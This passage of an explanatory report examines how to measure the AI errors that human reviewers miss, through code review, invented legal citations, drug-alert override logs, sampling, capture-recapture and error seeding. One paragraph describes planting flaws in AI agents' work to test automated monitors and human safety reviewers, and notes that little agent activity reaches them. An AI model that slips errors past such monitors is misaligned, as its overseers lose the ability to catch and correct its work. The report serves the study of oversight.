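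Baumann and colleagues warn that a higher share of accepted code could mean either that the code is better or that people check it less. The security figures make the second explanation more plausible but don't prove it, because vibe coders may build different kinds of software and scanners sometimes flag harmless code.

Researchers who want to separate errors from preferences can already use public data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another tool, SpecStory, whose users had put their chat histories in public code repositories. These records contain the requests, the agent's actions and the user's replies, so a reader can often tell what the user objected to. But they come from people who chose to work in public, and a bank's programmers might behave differently.

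### Rejected and reverted code

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared project. Others may review it before someone merges it into the project or closes it without using it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

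The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as a slight decline, though it means that the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, they found that AI-authored pull requests were merged about as often as others, so the rise should not be read as a measure of bad AI code.

A pull request can go unmerged for many reasons besides an error. For example, the team may drop the feature, a colleague may fix the same problem first, or the reviewer may prefer another design. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bots' pull requests were less likely to be merged, and suggests that they may be of lower quality or fit the project's needs poorly. It also notes that a pull request may stay open because reviewers are overloaded.

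Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests from people and AI agents. In both groups, the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on whether a project merged the work. A rejection may therefore reflect how much the maintainers trust the submitter as well as what they found in the code.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that someone checked the code and found it sound. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share a person approved without comment stayed at around half.

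Open-source projects have similar gaps. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that a person wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for those without it.

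These comments are often the only written trace of what a reviewer caught. Fewer comments could mean fewer errors, but the rate fell almost as far for work with no trace of AI, so better AI code is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reviewers probably have less time for each line. (Some of the apparently human code may also have come from AI that left no trace.)

Some escaped errors become visible later, when a programmer reverts a change (removes it after it has been merged). He et al. found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests as AI use grew. Programmers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged.

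He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. However, they counted pull requests that performed a revert without tracing which AI-authored changes were undone, so their data don't give a revert rate for AI-written code. Faults that both reviewers and users miss also appear in neither the rejections nor the reverts.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known count in law is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It lists court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

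Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. He says he does not track fake citations more broadly.

The total depends on whether suspected cases are included. Lee (2026) counted 100 British cases, both suspected and confirmed, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

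Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves. Among the US entries, Vaquill counted 885 people without a lawyer and 587 entries that involved one. Only 116 of those 587 entries record a professional sanction.

Nearly every entry is an escaped error, because the false material got past whoever prepared the document. Usually somebody, such as the opposing lawyer or the judge, caught it later. In the Crown Prosecution Service case, catching the error took eight months. But none of the fields Vaquill describes records who noticed the error or how long it took, so the database can't show which checks work.

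Nobody counts the invented citations that a lawyer or colleague removes before filing. For example, an AI tool at one law firm might invent 100 citations, of which the lawyers remove 99. A tool at another firm might invent one, which nobody there notices. If a judge finds the remaining citation from each firm, the database gets one entry for each, and the entries don't show that the first tool was far less reliable or that the first firm's lawyers caught nearly all of its errors. The database also omits false citations that no one has noticed, so it can't be used to calculate what share of them judges and opposing lawyers catch.

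Two US cases that Vaquill describes show that finding an error doesn't always stop it. In Colorado, a lawyer found the problem in his filing before the hearing but did not tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. In Oregon, someone deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that went with them. The court ruled that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up. Anyone comparing the two drafts would have seen that the false citations were gone, and could easily have mistaken this for a successful catch.

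Courts can also miss errors in their own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order issued by a federal court in Mississippi. A law clerk had used generative AI to prepare the order, which cited a decision that did not exist, misquoted legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court said that the original draft should never have been entered on the record. In October 2026 an appeal court vacated a later injunction in the case and ordered the case to be transferred to another judge.

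The trend is unclear. In July 2026, Langham (2026) used Charlotin's data to describe a "rapid acceleration" in the United States, from 37 instances in 2024 to 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research showing that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026.

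These accounts can both be true, since a year's total can be higher than the previous year's while the quarterly numbers fall. The decline is unlikely to come from lawyers giving up on AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

One hopeful explanation is that lawyers now catch more false citations before filing, or that AI tools produce fewer. But judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem, and researchers may not yet have found the most recent decisions. A count of caught errors would help to separate these explanations. Lawyers would be removing fewer false citations from drafts if AI tools had improved, and a larger share of them if lawyers had become more careful.

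### Corrections in newsrooms

It is unclear whether any newsroom logs the errors its editors find in AI drafts before publication. Corrections are the record of errors that newspapers most readily make public, and they cover errors that editors missed. Even that record is incomplete, because someone has to notice the mistake after publication and the paper has to agree that it was one.

Suppose an AI tool summarises a council meeting and attributes a remark to the wrong councillor. If an editor checks the recording and corrects the name before publication, readers never see the error. If she misses it and the councillor complains, the paper may print a correction. A rise in printed corrections could therefore mean that the AI drafts got worse, that editors checked them less carefully, or that more readers complained.

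The article's editing history might include the change of name, but, as with doctors' notes, someone would have to distinguish it from edits that only changed the style.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Risk scores are easier to study than AI-drafted text, such as police reports, because researchers can sometimes recalculate what the score should have been. Researchers did this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a fault in a child-welfare tool. The data come from 2015 to 2017, well before agencies began using today's generative AI.

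When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It used records from several public agencies to estimate each child's risk of being removed from home and the risk that someone would report the family again. It converted these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest.

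The tool marked a case as a "mandatory" screen-in if any child had a score of 18 or more for removal from home, but workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

The fault was in the data that the tool retrieved during calls. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, for instance for items in a family's history, so the displayed score could be wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The rest were accidental, but in effect they served the same purpose as errors planted to test whether people catch them.

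The researchers first confirmed that workers paid attention to the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. The researchers then looked at cases where the tool had displayed the label.

| Cases displayed as mandatory | Investigated | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 66% | 34% |
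| Those that should not have had the label | 57% | 43% |

Workers rejected 43% of the wrong labels, compared with a third of mandatory labels overall. They would probably have rejected many of the wrong ones even if they couldn't tell which were wrong, so 43% isn't strictly a detection rate. The gap of nine percentage points is a better guide to how well they could tell the difference, though it slightly understates the effect because the overall rate in the first row includes the wrong labels too.

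The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at a roughly constant rate, however low the displayed score was. Workers seem to have recognised many of the high-risk families without the tool's help.

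The outcomes of later investigations support their judgment. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families in that 11-to-15 group whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the tool's own formula. Elsewhere in the comparison, a score is "wrong" only if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, and even the corrected score could have been a poor guide to a particular child's safety.

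Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers adjusted for these errors, except in the highest range of scores. Even within one office using one tool, the chance of catching an error depended on whether the score was too high or too low.

These results look better than those from the experiments in which clinicians corrected only about a third of wrong AI answers, but the tasks were very different. The hotline workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, including the history that the tool had wrongly counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well, which can't be determined from the 2016–2017 data.

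Research on US courts gives other reasons for caution about overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable racial difference in Allegheny.

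The call workers often did not follow the wrong scores, but the county discovered the fault only some time after it had introduced the tool. A worker who thinks a score is too low can investigate the family and take the next call without learning that a database query has failed or that colleagues are seeing the same problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but that this detail could also have made them trust the score more and check the original records less.

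## What does a count of overrides show?

The override rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that people reject or replace. It is easy to collect, because software can count rejections without anyone determining whether the person or the AI was right. But a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss.

Hospitals have had this problem for more than 20 years with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. An organisation can still estimate how many errors people miss, but it needs evidence from outside the log.

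### What goes into an override rate

If every output is simply right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, three rates determine how many overrides the log contains:

- e, the AI's error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides.
- f, the false-override rate, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides anyway.

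Out of N outputs, e × N are wrong, and the reviewer overrides a share d of them. The other (1 − e) × N are right, and the reviewer overrides a share f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the override rate, O:

O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose an AI's outputs are wrong at rate e, and its reviewer overrides a fraction d of the wrong outputs and a fraction f of the correct ones. The override rate is then O = e·d + (1 − e)·f, where the first term is the rate of interceptions and the second is the rate of false overrides. The log records only O, which is not enough to work out e, d and f. An override rate of 5% could come from an AI that is never wrong and a reviewer who wrongly rejects one output in 20, or from an AI that is always wrong and a reviewer who catches one error in 20.

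Less extreme cases are just as hard to tell apart. Here are two invented units, each of which reviews 10,000 outputs.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 45% |
| False-override rate (f) | 1% | 1.06% |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Interceptions | 450 | 450 |
| False overrides | 95 | about 95 |
| **Overrides in the log** | **545** | **about 545** |
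| **Escaped errors** | **50** | **550** |

Checking which of the 545 overrides were justified would not show that Unit B lets through 11 times as many errors. The check gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that prove to be real errors, which is 450 out of 545, or 83%, in both units. An expert who read every entry in both logs could say only that each unit's AI made at least 450 errors.

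### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Suppose Unit A's overrides drop from 545 to about 320 over a year, with the same number of outputs. The AI may have improved, as the unit's manager might conclude, or the reviewers may be catching fewer of its errors. If the AI's error rate had halved to 2.5% and nothing else had changed, the log would contain about 320 overrides and 25 errors would escape. The log would contain the same number of overrides if the AI had stayed the same and the reviewers were catching only 45% of its errors, but 275 errors would escape.

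Both changes could also happen together, because people may check less carefully when they rarely find errors. With an error rate of 2.5% and a detection rate of 45%, Unit A would log only 210 overrides. The AI would make half as many errors as before, but about 138 would go undetected instead of 50.

A rising override rate is also hard to interpret, because the AI may have got worse, or the reviewers may have become more careful or simply fussier. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations track rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily show good oversight and should be read alongside individual cases.

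The contents of the log also change as an AI improves. If Unit A's error rate fell to 0.5% while its reviewers stayed exactly as good, they would catch 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 100 correct outputs. The positive predictive value would fall from 83% to 31%, so most entries in the log would not be near-misses.

An override rate is more useful when compared with a separate measurement of how often the AI is wrong. Ghanem (2026) proposes this comparison for software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't really reviewing it. The comparison also gives a minimum number of escaped errors. Unit B's AI is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewers override only 5.45% of outputs, so even if every override were justified, at least 455 errors must have escaped. But an override rate that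 matches or exceeds the error rate doesn't show that reviewers caught every error. Unit A's reviewers override slightly more outputs than the AI gets wrong, and 50 errors still escape.

Records of how hard people checked are a poor substitute for the detection rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, so a log of their activity would have recorded plenty of checking, but they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

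### Drug alerts in hospitals

The longest-kept override logs come from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and warns her about problems such as an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. She can change the order or override the alert. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, so they are much simpler than a language model, but their logs have the same gaps.

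Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, estimates the override rate at 79.8%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90%.

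These rates could mean that doctors ignore good advice, or that the software gives a lot of bad advice. To find out, researchers ask pharmacists or physicians to judge from patients' records whether each override in a sample was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such judgments. The overall share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

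One of those studies, of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011, shows how little the override rate indicates by itself.

| What the alert was about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |

Doctors overrode all three types of alert at nearly the same rate. But if the experts were right, 1,000 allergy alerts led to about 62 inappropriate overrides, while 1,000 kidney alerts led to about 686. A hospital that wanted fewer overrides might reasonably switch off many of the allergy alerts, but doing the same with the kidney alerts could hurt people.

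The experts' verdicts are uncertain. Poly and colleagues list two studies of interaction alerts in intensive care, both from around 2016. Doctors overrode about 87% of the alerts in one and 91.9% in the other, yet the experts judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. Part of this gap may be real, but the studies also developed their own criteria. Experts within a study usually agreed closely with each other, which suggests that they applied the criteria consistently but doesn't show that the criteria were right.

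An appropriate override also doesn't always mean that the alert was wrong. A doctor may be right to prescribe two drugs that interact, as the software warned, because the patient needs both and the doctor will watch for side effects. A reviewer may likewise be right to override AI advice that is accurate but incomplete.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues found no work that had tested whether a high override rate is a sign of "alert fatigue", in which doctors stop paying attention because they see too many alerts, although researchers often treat it as one. Ray and colleagues suggest tracking the share of appropriate responses instead, and looking for a lasting fall from an established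 baseline.

They also reason that tired doctors would override every type of alert at a similar rate, whereas doctors who misjudge a particular danger would override some types more than others. By this test, the overrides in a recent set of allergy alerts look like the result of fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

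However, nearly all of those alerts may have been pointless. The software produced an average of 11 alerts per patient, and many concerned itching or nausea, which are often side effects rather than allergies. If almost every alert is wrong, even a doctor who reads each one carefully will override almost all of them.

A high override rate sometimes points to a fault in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for the current admission, and nurses couldn't take any action from within it. A raw override count doesn't show whether the alert or the person overriding it was right, and perhaps its best use is to identify alerts with unusually high override rates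 so that they can be checked.

### What doctors give as their reasons

Many systems prompt doctors to pick a reason for each override, but the most common reasons give little information about whether the alert was bad or the doctor ignored it.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). Taken at face value, both reasons mean the doctor believed the alert and planned to act on it. The log still counts them as overrides because the doctor didn't cancel the prescription.

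But a doctor in a hurry may also pick "will monitor" because it is the quickest way to close the window. O'Sullivan and colleagues found "will monitor" among the most common reasons across studies and concluded that such reasons give little insight into alert fatigue. Someone has to look for the blood tests in the patient's record to learn whether the doctor did monitor the patient.

Letting people write their own reasons helps, but the comments need some cleaning up. *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarise comments on alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers first had to remove empty comments, single characters, entries like "na" and "ok", and text that looked like passwords. They also chose alerts with at least 20 comments, so the 3,919 comments they analysed provide little information about alerts that people dismissed without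 commenting.

Reading the patients' records is slower but more informative. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides of interaction alerts in US primary care, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. It rated 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to specific dangers, including serotonin syndrome (a potentially fatal drug reaction) and sharp falls in blood pressure. Those 158 are much closer to a list of near-misses than the log was, although some of the patients may have come to harm. The sample was only 3.3% of the overrides and came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the percentage may not apply to others.

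A clinician's override rate may not be a good guide to how well they choose which alerts to override. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, found that prescribers with the highest override rates made only slightly fewer appropriate choices than the rest. Reviewers judged 29.4% of all 289 overrides in the sample appropriate.

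All these judgments concern overrides, so they don't show how often doctors accepted a mistaken alert and changed a prescription that had been fine. Those changes are the escaped errors in this setting. Doctors accepted about 40% of the alerts in the primary-care study.

### Working back to the error rate

If an organisation knows the detection rate and the false-override rate, it can rearrange the formula to find how often the AI was wrong:

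e = (O − f) ÷ (d − f)

For Unit B, this is (5.45% − 1.06%) ÷ (45% − 1.06%), or about 10%, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same calculation with imperfect tests to estimate how many people have a disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to AI models that grade other models' work.

The right values for d and f are hard to get. A manager in Unit B who used Unit A's rates would calculate an error rate of 5%, half the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both values from a separate set of outputs with known correct answers. For human reviewers, those outputs should come from the same kind of work they usually review, and they should check them under the same time pressure.

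The estimate is also less precise when reviewers are bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance is proportional to 1/(d − f)². The gap between d and f is 89 percentage points in Unit A and about 44 in Unit B, so with everything else equal, the margin of error would be about twice as wide in Unit B. If reviewers reject right and wrong outputs equally often, d − f is zero and the formula gives no answer, because their overrides contain no information about the AI.

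The three main ways to get the missing numbers are checking a sample of what people accepted, giving two reviewers the same outputs, and planting errors. Each relies on assumptions that can easily fail.

### Checking what people accepted

The most direct method is to pick some accepted outputs at random and check them thoroughly. Units A and B each accepted about 9,455 outputs. Checking a random 300 from each should turn up one or two errors in Unit A and about 17 in Unit B. That difference is easily large enough to tell the units apart, even though their logs look identical.

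The sample also gives an estimate of the detection rate, provided someone has sorted the overrides into interceptions and false ones:

detection rate = interceptions ÷ (interceptions + estimated escaped errors)

For Unit A, this would be 450 ÷ (450 + 50), or 90%, if the sample matched the true rate. But small samples are imprecise when errors are rare. If the checker found two errors among 300 accepted outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong outputs would run from about 0.2% to 2.4%, so Unit A might have anywhere from 17 to 227 escaped errors. Finding no errors wouldn't prove there were none. In that case, an approximation called the "rule of three" puts the upper limit at 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, which would still allow about 95 escaped errors.

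*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example of such checking, for an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. The 95% confidence interval for the gate's detection rate was 0% to 14.3%. These results don't measure human attention, but a human reviewer's detection rate could be calculated the same way.

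The Rogan–Gladen formula is useless here. A count of zero could come from a perfect agent or from a gate that catches nothing, and only reading the conversations could show which.

This happened because the gate didn't use notes from the AI model that scored the agent's work. In a larger set of 220 conversations, that model had noted a suspected bug in 125. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. Something similar could happen if human reviewers notice a problem but have no button for reporting it.

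A sample gives a reliable estimate of escaped errors only if it is random and the checker finds every error in it. If the checker finds only half of them, the estimate will be half the true figure. An expert checking a finished note, for example, needs the recording to notice that the AI left out a symptom the patient mentioned.

Checkers can also flag correct work as wrong. In another of Zhang and colleagues' batches, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues. A second reviewer, assigned to try to refute each one, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. Counting all 147 as errors would have made the agent look considerably worse than it was.

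### Giving the same outputs to two reviewers

It is possible to estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed, even if nobody knows the right answers in advance. Suppose Ana and Ben independently read the same AI drafts. Ana finds 40 errors, and Ben finds 30, including 20 that Ana also found.

Ben found 20 of Ana's 40, so he seems to catch about half of all errors. If his 30 are half of the total, there are about 60 errors altogether. Between them they found 50 (40 + 30 − 20), so they probably missed about 10. In general:

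total errors ≈ (found by Ana × found by Ben) ÷ found by both

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in 1975. Ecologists use the same idea, called "capture-recapture", to estimate how many animals live in an area from how many turn up in two separate catches. Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the estimate is usually close to the truth when a text contains many errors. His proof guarantees nothing for as few as 60 errors, and a common approximation puts the 95% range for this example at about 50 to 70. Ana and Ben could therefore have missed anywhere from almost no errors to about 20.

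The method assumes that Ben is equally likely to find an error whether or not Ana found it. This is often false, because some errors are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose the drafts contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and each reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
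| Found by each reviewer | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 81 | 85 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125 errors. Ana and Ben found 115 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about 10. They actually missed 85, nearly all of them subtle.

Even mild dependence between reviewers can distort an estimate of how many errors they missed. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) works through a case that can be read as three reviewers who each find roughly half of the errors. The second finds 60% of what the first found and 50% of what the first missed. Together the three find 87.5% of the errors, but a calculation that wrongly treats the first two as independent gives 95.4%, which puts the share missed at under 5% instead of 12.5%. More data wouldn't fix this, because the assumption of independence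 is wrong.

The formula can also give too high a total. This happens if Ana concentrates on numbers and Ben on citations, because they will then rarely find the same errors.

More elaborate models can help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which is about software testing, describes versions that let bugs vary in how hard they are to find, testers vary in skill, or both. But these models need more reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four people for a suitable estimate.

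Few workplaces could have four people check every draft, but they could do it for a small sample. They would have to change the usual order of work. A pharmacist normally sees a prescription after the doctor has corrected it, so the two can't find the same error. The overlap is then zero, and the formula can't be used. Both reviewers need the original AI output, and neither should see the other's changes.

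Using a second AI model as one of the reviewers would be cheaper, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. Ghanem points out that two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text. People's errors aren't fully independent either. He cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

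### Planting errors on purpose

The experiment with faulty patient messages used planted, or "seeded", errors for a single session, but an organisation could use them continuously. The software engineer Harlan Mills developed error seeding in 1972 to estimate how many bugs remained in a program.

Suppose a manager inserts 50 errors into AI drafts and the reviewers catch 35 of them, or 70%. In the same drafts, they also catch 140 errors that the AI made. If they catch 70% of those too, the AI made 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 errors, and 60 escaped. The general formula is:

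total AI errors ≈ AI errors caught × (errors planted ÷ planted errors caught)

The 140 must be real errors, so someone still has to remove the false overrides first. The estimate is also rough, because only 50 errors were planted. Catching 35 of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 56% to 81%, which would mean that between 33 and 109 errors escaped.

The bigger problem is that reviewers may find planted errors more easily than real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that the method depends on the two being equally easy to find, but people tend to plant errors that are simple to describe and manage. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites evidence that planting errors has worked well for estimating how many easy errors remain, but not how many difficult ones. In the example,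 if reviewers catch only half of the AI's own errors, the AI made 280 errors and 140 of them escaped, more than twice the estimate.

One solution is to reuse real AI errors that people have caught before. These would look authentic, but they are all errors that somebody was able to catch. An organisation would do better to include some that reviewers missed and someone found later.

Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring whether a reviewer tends to fail on the same things as the AI. It is the share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted errors they miss. The ratio could also help judge the planted errors themselves, though he doesn't suggest this. If reviewers miss 50% of the AI's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is about 1.7. Either the reviewers share the AI's blind spots or the planted errors are too easy, and in both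 cases seeding would underestimate the number of errors that escape. A ratio of 1 would mean that seeding gives a fair estimate. His paper reports no measurements of this ratio, and calculating it requires a set of known AI errors, which again means checking accepted outputs. But an organisation could do this once or twice a year and rely on seeding in between.

Planted errors are also risky. If a reviewer misses a false dose that her manager inserted, the software must remove it before the note reaches the patient's record. Otherwise, the hospital would have trouble justifying the deliberate error to the patient.

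### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have used seeding routinely for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The security officer decides whether the bag is safe, and the software records whether they spotted the threat.

Real bombs are so rare that an airport could never measure detection by waiting for them, and checking a random sample of accepted bags would almost certainly find none. Planting fake threats lets airports measure detection and also gives officers practice and feedback, and many countries require it. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few of them must have more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

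*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied a European airport where officers detected 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate how realistic 600 of the images were, and estimated that 34% of all projections looked unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun lying in plain view, where no attacker would put it.

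The threat looked unrealistic much more often when the software placed it among loose items in a tray (65%) than when it placed it inside a bag (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats officers would catch. They still consider the score useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on it also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

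In AI review too, a hospital could use planted errors to tell that one team catches fewer than another, or that a team's detection rate has fallen since last year, even if the errors were somewhat too easy to catch. It would need much more realistic errors to estimate how many of the AI's mistakes reach patients.

Seeding errors may also change how often people catch them. People are worse at finding targets that rarely appear, and airports show screening officers fake threats partly to keep them alert. Doctors who expect a planted error every day may read AI drafts more carefully. That would be good for patients, but their detection rate wouldn't apply to a hospital that doesn't plant errors.

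*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies do something similar by planting flaws in their AI agents' work and reporting what share gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It compares this with medical laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. The measure would include errors that no person had a chance to catch, which an override log leaves out. That gap could be very large, since less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, according to the paper. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has already planted failures in records of agents' work to test monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those tests did not measure what people missed.

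## Do the errors people catch resemble the errors that do harm?

Studying the real AI errors in an organisation's override log will help prevent harm only if they share causes with the errors that get through. Safety researchers call this assumption the common cause hypothesis, and research on railways gives it some support. It is harder to defend for AI, because the errors that do harm are mostly ones that nobody noticed in time, and these may have different causes from the errors reviewers catch. Even so, investigating an obvious error can reveal a fault that also produces subtle ones. An error that came close to doing harm before it was caught deserves more attention than one that didn't.

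### The argument for studying near-misses

The case for collecting near-misses has four steps:

1. Near-misses are much more common than accidents, so they give investigators more to study.
2. Near-misses and accidents have the same causes.
3. Investigators can find those causes from the record of a near-miss.
4. Removing the causes of near-misses therefore prevents accidents too.

Hardly anyone disputes that near-misses are more common than accidents. Most of the disagreement is about whether the two have the same causes. If they don't, an organisation could eliminate a thousand near-misses and still have just as many accidents.

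Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traces the idea that harmless and harmful accidents have similar causes to H. W. Heinrich, who worked mainly in the American insurance industry. In 1931 Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. He also sorted 50,000 accidents by cause and reported much the same causes at all three levels. But he gave each accident only one cause, seems to have chosen every cause himself, and didn't explain how he chose.

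Later studies found very different ratios. One, based on 1.75 million accident reports, estimated 600 incidents without injury or damage for each serious injury. German records suggested about 70,000 near-accidents for each death. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, written with two co-authors, rejected the common cause hypothesis, noting that electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of less severe injuries.

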